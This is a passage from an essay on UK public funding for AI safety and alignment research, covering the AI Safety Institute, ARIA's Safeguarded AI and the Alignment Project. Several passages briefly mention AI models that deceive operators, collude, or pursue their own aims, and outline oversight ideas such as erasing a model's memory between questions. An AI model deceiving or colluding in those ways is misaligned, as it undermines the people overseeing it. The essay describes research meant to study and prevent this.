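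The government first mentioned the taskforce in an update to its foreign and security policy. On 24 April 2023 Sunak, by now prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave it £100 million. They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had worked quickly and with unusual freedom during the pandemic.

The UK government's case was largely economic. It cited research suggesting that wide use of foundation models could triple national productivity growth, and a prediction that they would raise global GDP by 7% over a decade. It wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities and expected to start the first trials in public services within six months.

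Safety was part of the plan from the start. Donelan said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems, and that the taskforce would prioritise this so that the public and business would trust the systems enough to adopt them. UKRI had justified the autonomous systems programme in the same way in 2019. The April announcement did not mention the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI.

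Eight weeks later the taskforce had a chair, Ian Hogarth, and a new emphasis on safety. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a "key focus" for the coming months, in time for a global summit that autumn. Hogarth said that AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated".

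The £100 million was the same money, but in June ministers no longer mentioned spending it on infrastructure and procurement. They still hoped for growth and better public services. AI companies had also agreed to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models, which no British university could have obtained through a grant. Because Hogarth had invested in the industry, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe.

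The taskforce, which soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce, had to hire almost everyone it needed. In his first progress report that September, Hogarth wrote that when he arrived, the department employed one full-time researcher in frontier AI, who had three years' experience. After 11 weeks the team had 50 years of combined experience, and by the end of October it had 150.

Two years after the government promised to look into its own technical expertise, the department responsible for AI had one person who had worked on the most advanced systems. That starting point is more informative than the team's total years of experience, since 50 years could mean five veterans or 50 recent graduates. *Future Proof* had called such technical expertise "sorely lacking" in 2021, and its scheme to bring in more would have cost £1.5 million a year.

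### What changed ministers' minds

In her foreword to the AI Safety Institute's founding paper, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into spending far more on science. She wrote that rapid progress in AI had taken people by surprise. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology therefore gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" from further advances.

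This is the most direct account by a minister, and it is probably true but incomplete. Donelan wrote it a year after ChatGPT came out, when she had a new institute to justify. ChatGPT's release also doesn't explain the timing very well. It had been available for almost five months when ministers announced a taskforce aimed mainly at growth, and they prioritised safety research only in June.

In late May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A few days later, all three joined hundreds of researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called for a national laboratory to work on developing AI safely, though the change was probably under way by then.

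The order of events suggests that warnings from inside the industry mattered, though no minister seems to have said so explicitly in public. If the warnings did matter, the companies that built the technology had more influence in a few weeks than academics at Oxford and Cambridge had achieved since 2016. The academics had made a similar argument to MPs and civil servants, but they had no product that ministers could try for themselves.

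Donelan ended her discussion of the more disputed risks by quoting the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Seven years earlier, Rob Buckingham had warned MPs that too much science fiction would distract people from jobs and growth.

### The AI Safety Institute

The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. The institute kept the work on safety. Policy teams in the department took over the rest of the original mission, which was to find uses for AI in public services and build up British capabilities.

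Donelan's department promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024-25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The institute also got priority access to the AI Research Resource, including Isambard-AI, a new supercomputer in Bristol. This gave alignment researchers a pool of computing power, but only if they worked for or with the government.

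The institute was set up to test advanced AI systems, do basic research on safety, and share information with other governments, companies and academics. It was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and had no say over whether a company released one.

Loss of control was one of four subjects for the AI Safety Institute's first tests, along with misuse, effects on society, and the strength of a system's safeguards. Such tests are more useful for measuring the danger than for reducing it. Testers who find that a model can deceive its operators still don't know how to train one that won't. The department accepted that testing was not enough and said the institute would also do research that companies and universities were neglecting.

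Its examples of that research were modest. They included checking training data for bias, improving the science of testing, studying how new abilities emerge in models, and reducing the "filter bubble" effect, where a personalised assistant shows people only what they already agree with. None was specifically about training a system to pursue the goals its developers intended. These were only examples, and an alignment team at the institute later worked on that problem, but in 2023 the government was more willing to measure misaligned behaviour than to fund a solution.

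### Responsible AI UK

UKRI meanwhile carried on much as before. In June 2023, the month of Hogarth's appointment, it launched Responsible AI UK with £30.7 million, almost as much as it had put into the autonomous systems programme. Sarvapali Ramchurn, who had directed that programme's hub at Southampton, also led the new consortium. It aimed to bring together researchers from many disciplines to work out what responsible and trustworthy AI is, how to build it, and how it will affect society.

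In the AI Safety Institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that tests of AI's effects on society, such as bias and manipulation, would build on work by Responsible AI UK, the Turing Institute and several other British organisations, including the research programme BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides). The institute would draw on experts in safety-critical infrastructure and auditing to test safeguards. The department named no British programme or field that it could build on for loss of control.

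It may just have left some out. But this is roughly what one would expect after a decade in which public funders paid for ethics and assurance and supported alignment mainly by accident.

### The Systemic Safety Grants

The institute began giving grants to outside researchers in 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul that May, Donelan offered up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", which means making society better able to cope with AI. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives the example of research on curbing fake images through the platforms that spread them instead of the models that make them.

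Shahar Avin, who came to the institute from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, led the scheme with Christopher Summerfield, one of the institute's research directors. *Future Proof*, which Ord co-wrote, acknowledges Avin's help.

Labour won the general election in July and kept the scheme. In October the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he was focused on speeding up the adoption of AI and that "boosting public trust" was central to this. The argument from public trust predated both the Labour government and the AI Safety Institute. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the scheme's first phase would have £4 million for about 20 projects.

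EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel then judged those on merit and likely impact, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The institute, renamed by the time it announced the results in 2025, chose the final 20. The process was a compromise between the two ways of spending public money on science, since the research councils supplied the peer review and a body inside a government department made the decision.

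Most of the winning projects would have fitted easily into UKRI's older programmes. They covered AI in healthcare, law and high-hazard industries, as well as worker training, privacy and disinformation. Researchers at Coventry University studied the risks of using AI-generated data to develop driverless cars.

A few projects came closer to alignment. Philip Torr and two Oxford colleagues won funding to test and certify AI agents that operate computers. Teams in Edinburgh, Leeds and London studied how several AI agents behave together, including whether they might collude without being designed to.

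The Oxford roboticist Nick Hawes and the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang proposed changing how machines represent choices. An AI system usually gives each option a score, so one option must be better or the two must be equal. Chang has long argued for another possibility, which she calls parity. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in law and one in music. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year in the law job should settle the matter, but for most people it wouldn't. A system that could recognise such cases might leave the decision to a person instead of acting on a tiny difference in scores.

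The whole scheme belongs in the broad total, and perhaps a handful of its projects also belong in the narrow one. At up to £200,000 each, those projects would have cost less than about £1 million. In March 2025 the institute also opened a Challenge Fund for research on AI security, with grants of up to £200,000 for academics and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world (AI Security Institute's *Grants*).

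### ARIA and the Alignment Project

ARIA, one of the three bodies that *Future Proof* had suggested, started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The programme aims to build AI systems that can prove mathematically that another system will act safely in a given setting. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification and on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Michael Fisher's group took a similar approach to satellites and cruise control, but ARIA hopes to apply it to far more capable systems whose workings nobody wrote down. The programme counts towards the narrow total because of its purpose, and it is larger than any award of that kind found before 2023.

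On 30 July 2025, the AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million (AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025)). The institute wanted research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try.

By February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* could report a total of £27 million and the first 60 awards. Applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the winners from eight, according to the funding directory Granted AI. The two schemes compare as follows:

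| | Systemic Safety Grants (first phase) | Alignment Project (first round) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 300 | over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Maximum grant | £200,000 | £1 million |
| Total funding | about £4 million | £27 million |

In each scheme, about 7% of applicants succeeded, compared with 22% across UKRI in 2023-24. That suggests plenty of researchers wanted the funding, although many worked abroad or in other subjects, and some may have become interested in alignment only recently.

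The institute looked beyond computer science. At Yale and MIT, Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Economists have long studied how to write rules for people who know more than the rule-maker and may not be honest, and anyone overseeing a very capable AI system faces the same problem. Unlike employers with their employees, however, developers can control what an AI system remembers. For instance, an overseer could ask a system the same question several times and erase its memory after each answer, which would make it hard for the system to keep a false story consistent.

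LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a checker that judges claims without pursuing aims of its own would have less reason to deceive anyone.

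Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the training process. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, but many settings of those numbers perform equally well, and developers can't easily predict which one they will get. Some settings may produce a model that does what its developers intended, and others a model that only appears to. With the Stanford method, the chance that training ends in a given region of possible settings follows a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to steer training towards the better ones. The team still has to show that this works on large models.

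All of this falls within the narrow definition, but not all of the £27 million is British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include UKRI, ARIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the Canadian and Australian governments, and several charities and investors. The British public share was therefore less than £21.4 million, but the institute has not published the exact figure. It is also somewhat awkward that AI companies are paying for research that might show their products to be unsafe, though the institute ran the selection with expert reviewers.

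In February 2026 the institute said that applications for the next round would open that summer. But by August it said on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants (AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*). There was still no sign of a second round at the start of December.

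## Why the money went to assurance and ethics

British ministers and funders seem never to have explained in public why they had no programme on keeping highly capable AI under control. Former advisers, critics and people who ran the funding have since described how they and others made these choices. Their accounts and the documents of the time support five explanations, each of which predicts something different, though several could be true at once.

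| Explanation | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Scientific advisers thought general AI was remote | Advisers say so, and money follows when opinion changes |
| AI policy was industrial policy | Ministers treat risk mainly as an obstacle to adoption |
| Officials and academics feared another GM crops controversy | Documents mention it, and the money goes on winning public trust |
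| Funders took their themes from established research communities | Groups that help shape a programme go on to win its grants |
| Few British academics asked for alignment money | Requests are rare, and funders respond when one arrives |

### Advisers who thought general AI was remote

Nick Jennings and his fellow scientific witnesses told MPs this in 2016, and the Lords took a similar view in 2018, relying on evidence from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

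Alex Chalmers, an editor at Works in Progress, investigated the roots of this scepticism in his essay *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), interviewing academics, civil servants, research funders and people who had worked at the Turing Institute. He concluded that Britain's senior computer scientists were strongest in symbolic AI and probabilistic modelling, and at first saw DeepMind's work as a glitzier version of 1980s neural networks. They doubted that deep learning would keep improving as networks grew, and some forecast an "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding. One academic familiar with the AI Council told him that its members had advised the government that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was nothing new.

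Most of these interviews are anonymous, and Chalmers is openly hostile to the institute, but an insider's account fits part of his story. Ministers had set up the institute to do data science, and in slides looking back on its ten years (University of Cambridge, 2025), the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft recalled that he knew "nearly zero about AI" when he started.

The institute's senior researchers replied to their critics in 2023 that language models had taken the whole world by surprise. Chalmers points out that Ian Hogarth, later the chair of the taskforce, had covered such models in his 2019 annual report on AI. National newspapers had also covered OpenAI's decision that year to hold back GPT-2, an early language model.

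Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, made much the same defence in January 2026. According to Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), he told the Lords that AGI had been more of a thought experiment than a serious possibility when he took his first AI course in 1999, and that the technology was now moving "far faster than anyone has expected". "Anyone" is too strong, because MPs had heard in 2016 that experts gave human-level AI perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s.

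Ministers changed their stated view before they changed their spending, which weakens this explanation. In 2021 they wrote that they took the risk of misaligned AGI seriously, but no alignment programme followed.

Some officials had also heard private warnings, which James Phillips, a former science adviser in Number 10, described in *Mind games* (2023). Researchers at technology companies told his team that they were much closer to superintelligence than public discussion suggested, and some were frightened because they didn't know how to control what they were building. Phillips gives no dates, but at least some of these conversations probably took place before ChatGPT came out, because Dominic Cummings brought him into Number 10 and Cummings left in 2020.

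The advisers' scepticism therefore explains a lot about where the money went up to about 2020, when few senior scientists were giving ministers a different view, but much less about where it went in the next two years.

### AI policy as industrial policy

A 2024 essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, divides British AI policy since 2010 into four periods, ending with a turn to AI safety in 2023. According to the essay, growth of the AI sector was the "paramount purpose" of the Hall-Pesenti review and the Sector Deal. From 2020, ministers emphasised public trust as a way to spread the benefits of data and AI through the economy.

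That matches the reasons UKRI gave for the autonomous systems programme and Chalmers's account of how Responsible AI UK began. He says the new technology department pressed UKRI to free up money so that the department could show investment in five "critical technologies". UKRI put together a £250 million fund from old budgets but struggled to find projects worth paying for. It turned to the universities, and a group led by Southampton came up with Responsible AI UK. If this is right, UKRI started with technology money to spend and needed a proposal, rather than starting from a list of AI's dangers and picking the most serious.

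Nor was AI research short of money in general. The value of EPSRC's portfolio in AI technologies rose from £56 million in 2016 to £128 million in 2022, and its AI training portfolio from £31 million to £102 million, according to the University of York's *How has the research landscape for safe autonomous systems changed?*

However, wanting growth isn't by itself a reason to favour assurance over alignment. A company will struggle to sell an AI agent if customers suspect the agent of pursuing its own aims, so a minister who cared only about adoption would have had reason to fund alignment once such agents looked likely. Michelle Donelan made a similar argument about the reliability of foundation models in April 2023. The government that set up the AI Safety Institute that November was as keen on growth as its predecessors.

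The industrial motive explains why funders concentrated on products that were nearly ready to sell. It left a gap in research funding only when combined with the belief that very capable AI was decades away.

Industrial policy also changed too often to suit a problem that might take decades to solve. The AI Now Institute essay cites a count of 11 growth plans or economic strategies since 2010, under nine business secretaries and seven chancellors. Chalmers counts seven sets of priority technologies between 2012 and 2023. A minister who started a programme on AGI in 2014 would have had little reason to expect a successor to continue it, though several technology programmes survived these changes.

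### The memory of GM crops

Scientists and funders worried about repeating the controversy over genetically modified crops. Jennings told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2016 that Britain had handled embryo research well because Mary Warnock's inquiry and the regulator that followed it had dealt with the public's concerns. He said the public had been brought in too late on GM crops. He thought general AI was a distant prospect but wanted public discussion of it to begin at once.

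Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Britain's success with AI would depend largely on policy that took account of public concerns. Four years later, according to Horizon, the founders of the autonomous systems hub began their case for it with the same worry about public opinion.

If this fear had driven the budget, a large share should have gone on public dialogue and research into attitudes. Some did, including about £3 million for the Heriot-Watt group that studied trust. But most of the programme's themes were largely engineering problems, such as security, resilience and verification. The trust that mattered wasn't always the public's, either. At the 2016 hearing, Rob Buckingham gave the example of oil and chemical companies, which would have to trust robots before paying for them to inspect dangerous sites.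 Any supplier of new equipment has to win its customers' trust, even without a public controversy.

The GM comparison probably affected how funders described their programmes more than what they paid for. Fear of a backlash could also have led a research council to fund alignment research, since MPs kept asking about machines getting out of control. But the witnesses recommended regulation, demonstrations and openness, because they thought the danger was remote.

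### Who was in the room

Helen Niblock, a senior EPSRC official, told the University of York that members of its assurance group had talked to the council while it was developing the business case for the autonomous systems programme. She said these conversations, which covered topics for the research groups that the programme would fund, influenced the programme's strategy and priorities. York then won funding for one of those groups in open competition.

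There is nothing improper in this, because a research council has to consult specialists, and Niblock said she didn't know who else would have done York's work on safety assurance. The interview is unusually direct evidence that an established community helped decide what the £33 million was for, although it comes from a page promoting York's achievements, which may exaggerate York's influence.

EPSRC broadly intended the ideas to come from the research community. UKRI's *Big Ideas initiative* describes the scheme from which the programme grew as a way to develop "community-driven" ideas that might not emerge from "top-down" strategy. King's College London likewise calls the programme "community-led". Chalmers (2025) was more critical, blaming the 2010 to 2015 government for handing science policy to universities, research councils "and other vested interests".

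Industry partners increased the advantage. Philip Nelson told MPs in 2016 that one criterion in EPSRC's competitions was how many companies a bidder could bring in. A partnership on autonomous systems, launched in 2012, had about 16 universities and perhaps twice as many companies. He expected a future national programme to start with the fields in which Britain was already strong. Someone studying the control of AGI in 2016 had few possible partners beyond DeepMind, whereas a roboticist could bring in a carmaker.

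Government sponsors also mattered. Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026) found that 80% to 90% of the fund's programmes reported government involvement in their preparation, delivery and oversight. Departments had obvious reasons to support research on vehicles and drones, but it is harder to say which department would have sponsored AGI research in 2018.

Peer review may have been another obstacle, because some leading figures in AI ethics reject AI safety as a field. Chalmers quotes Joanna Bryson, a co-author of what he calls Britain's first national AI ethics policy, dismissing it as "transhumanist nonsense". A reviewer who thought that would have marked down a proposal on alignment. But a remark from the 2020s is weak evidence of how panels judged proposals in the 2010s, and nobody has published a list of alignment proposals that panels rejected.

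UKRI could also create demand for research, as its separate competition on responsibility shows, and it could have held one on alignment. The Big Ideas scheme also took suggestions from researchers, but the published accounts don't show whether anyone suggested work on controlling advanced AI. Most suggestions never led directly to funding, so an alignment proposal might have failed for ordinary reasons.

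Despite these doubts, the influence of established communities best explains what the autonomous systems programme contained. It is the only explanation that accounts for the choice of themes and partners and for some of the winners.

### What the alignment researchers asked for

British academics raised AI risk with Parliament, as Huw Price did in 2016. But most of the researchers' formal proposals were for something other than research grants.

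The Future of Humanity Institute called in its evidence for industry and government bodies to regulate AI development, according to the Oxford Martin School (2016). In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, a later submission to Parliament, Toby Ord proposed a deputy national security adviser for extreme risks, an office to support the post and an independent institute to check the government's work. He put the cost at £8.26 million, including £4.12 million a year for the new bodies. They would cover several risks, including AI safety, biological security and the electricity grid.

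These researchers had reason not to press for public grants, since charities were paying for much of their work by 2016. Owen Cotton-Barratt told MPs that Britain had the "intellectual leadership" in studying AI's long-term effects, and that he knew of no academic centres elsewhere doing so. He wanted more research, but an official could have taken his remarks as a sign that the field was doing well without public money.

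The explanation fails its second test because funders did not respond when somebody did ask. *Future Proof* named the Turing Institute and the Southampton hub as possible funders in 2021, but neither started a programme on alignment, even though the hub still had money for small projects.

Low demand can also result from what funders offer. A lecturer might sensibly have proposed work on driverless cars, which had their own funding call, rather than on alignment, where the proposal would have had to compete with all of computer science. The shortage of requests therefore only partly excuses the funders before 2021, and does little to excuse them after that.

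### Why the change in 2023 was so fast

The councils could hardly have moved as fast as ministers wanted. Technopolis found that, between the government's spending reviews, the research budgets of councils and departments were tight and mostly committed, which left little room for large new programmes. Even with new money, the process took time. According to UKRI, one Big Idea, on helping people make sense of complex data, was developed during the 2020 spending review and led to a call for proposals in June 2022. By contrast, the taskforce received its £100 million in April 2023 and had a research team by September.

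This explains why the technology department spent the money itself, but not why it wanted to spend it on safety. Phillips wrote that concern over the speed of AI progress motivated the taskforce. He was close to these events but not neutral, since he had been a lead author of the report on AI that Tony Blair and William Hague published that June. But the government's own announcement in April was mostly about growth.

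That report argued, in a passage Chalmers quotes, that official channels had missed both the transformer and its use in language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. The Tony Blair Institute wrote on its page about the report that British institutions were "not configured" to deal with science and technology, particularly when they advance exponentially. Times Higher Education reported that Blair and Hague also wanted to wind down the Turing Institute's functions.

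The events of 2023 best fit a change of opinion, after ChatGPT and the companies' warnings, about how close very capable AI was. Industrial policy explains the April announcement but not the new emphasis in June. Under the GM comparison, we would expect no sudden change, and British academics had made no new request large enough to explain one.

Two initiatives from 2023 suggest that established research communities influenced where the money went. The same department supported both Responsible AI UK, which worked through UKRI and the universities, and the taskforce, which hired its own staff. ChatGPT was already famous when both started, but only the taskforce, which bypassed the research councils, centred its work on the most capable systems. The comparison is limited because the two initiatives had different purposes.

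Chalmers believes ministers created the institute because they were dissatisfied with the advice they got from universities. Some academics resented it. Wendy Hall, by then on the leadership team of Responsible AI UK, condemned a "tech bro takeover" of AI policy and accused the government of ignoring advanced work in universities. In his slides for the University of Cambridge, Crowcroft complained about "noisy side channels from government" that undermined the independence of research at the Turing Institute.

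Spending directly also had risks. Ministers had modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, but Phillips pointed out that the Vaccine Taskforce had a goal everybody understood, whereas governments didn't even agree that AI was a serious danger. Peer review is slow partly because it makes applicants justify their goals before they get the money.

### What the 2025 applications show

In 2025, the AI Security Institute invited proposals for alignment research and received more than 800. The institute said its funding would help remove barriers that had "historically limited" such research. Hundreds of researchers may have wanted to do this work for years but lacked funding.

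The number is poor evidence for this because the institute has not said how many applicants were British or how long they had been interested in alignment. Some projects also depend on systems that didn't exist in the 2010s. For example, nobody could have applied in 2016 to study how a large language model's training might go wrong.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call is a better guide to earlier demand. It funded 37 of almost 300 proposals, or about 12%. Ten years later, the British call drew more than two and a half times as many proposals and funded about 7% of them. The comparison is rough because the two calls had different scopes, but it suggests that some demand was unmet in 2015 and that the field then grew a good deal.

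If a tenth of the 2015 proposals had come from Britain, that would have been about 30. A British funder could probably have found enough good applicants for a £1–2 million competition, but it would have struggled to spend £33 million well.

### Was the emphasis reasonable at the time?

A funder in the mid-2010s had good reasons to prefer assurance and ethics to alignment research. Lenders, employers and public bodies were starting to use algorithms that could discriminate, and companies were testing self-driving cars that could kill people. Researchers could examine these systems, measure their failures and advise regulators on what to do about them, while alignment researchers were mostly reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

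Ord himself made one of the best arguments for waiting in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He compared planning for distant risks to being short-sighted, since the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see clearly. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later find that they chose the wrong danger or approach. Other researchers might have solved the problem anyway, or better tools might have made it easy.

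Like Cotton-Barratt two years later, Ord cited expert forecasts that put even odds on roughly human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. He thought that with that much time left, specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

The Cambridge project on self-improving AI, which charities funded in 2015, shows what he meant. It studied hypothetical agents that relied on mathematical proof, whereas the systems that alarmed ministers in 2023 were neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. The project may still prove useful, but a public funder who had spent £33 million on similar work would have had little to show for it by 2023. The £33 million for autonomous systems at least produced methods that people could apply to existing machines.

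Those who wanted an early start had several replies, some of which appear in Ord's essay. He thought that work which helps a field grow or improves its direction is worth more the sooner it happens, and perhaps ten times as much as ordinary work. Training is also more valuable early, because people have longer to use what they learn. Some research has to be done in sequence, though he was least sure of this argument. He also accepted that some early technical research might be needed to find out whether the danger was real, and to give the subject enough academic standing to attract other scientists.

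On this reasoning, a large programme of specific research would have been a mistake in 2014, but a few doctoral places would have been a good investment. A PhD student's research may soon be out of date, but the student can later supervise others, when the problem is easier to see.

Cotton-Barratt had told MPs that AI's potentially extreme effects justified an early start. That argument depends on how likely those effects were, and a 10% chance within 15 years is not negligible. It also depends on early research doing some good, which was hard to show in 2016.

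Research on AI risk became easier every year. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described failures that researchers could study in small learning systems, and by 2020 they also had GPT-3 to study. When Ord asked for alignment research in 2021, he wasn't necessarily contradicting what he had written in 2014, because the danger was now closer and easier to understand.

People who share his concerns still disagree about what the right balance would have been. An editor of the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again in 2026 and asked readers whether their movement should have spent the decade building money, influence and general expertise instead. One replied that growth had been a clear success, but the movement had repeatedly taken people and money away from the work that produced that growth.

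EPSRC and UKRI were probably right to put most of their AI risk money into assurance and ethics. The lack of any small, deliberate bet on alignment is harder to defend. One per cent of EPSRC's AI technologies portfolio in 2016 would have been £560,000, roughly the size of one ordinary research grant. A funder could reasonably have risked that much on an uncertain subject or declined to. By 2022 the same share would have been £1.28 million, ministers had acknowledged the danger in print, and researchers had systems to experiment on.
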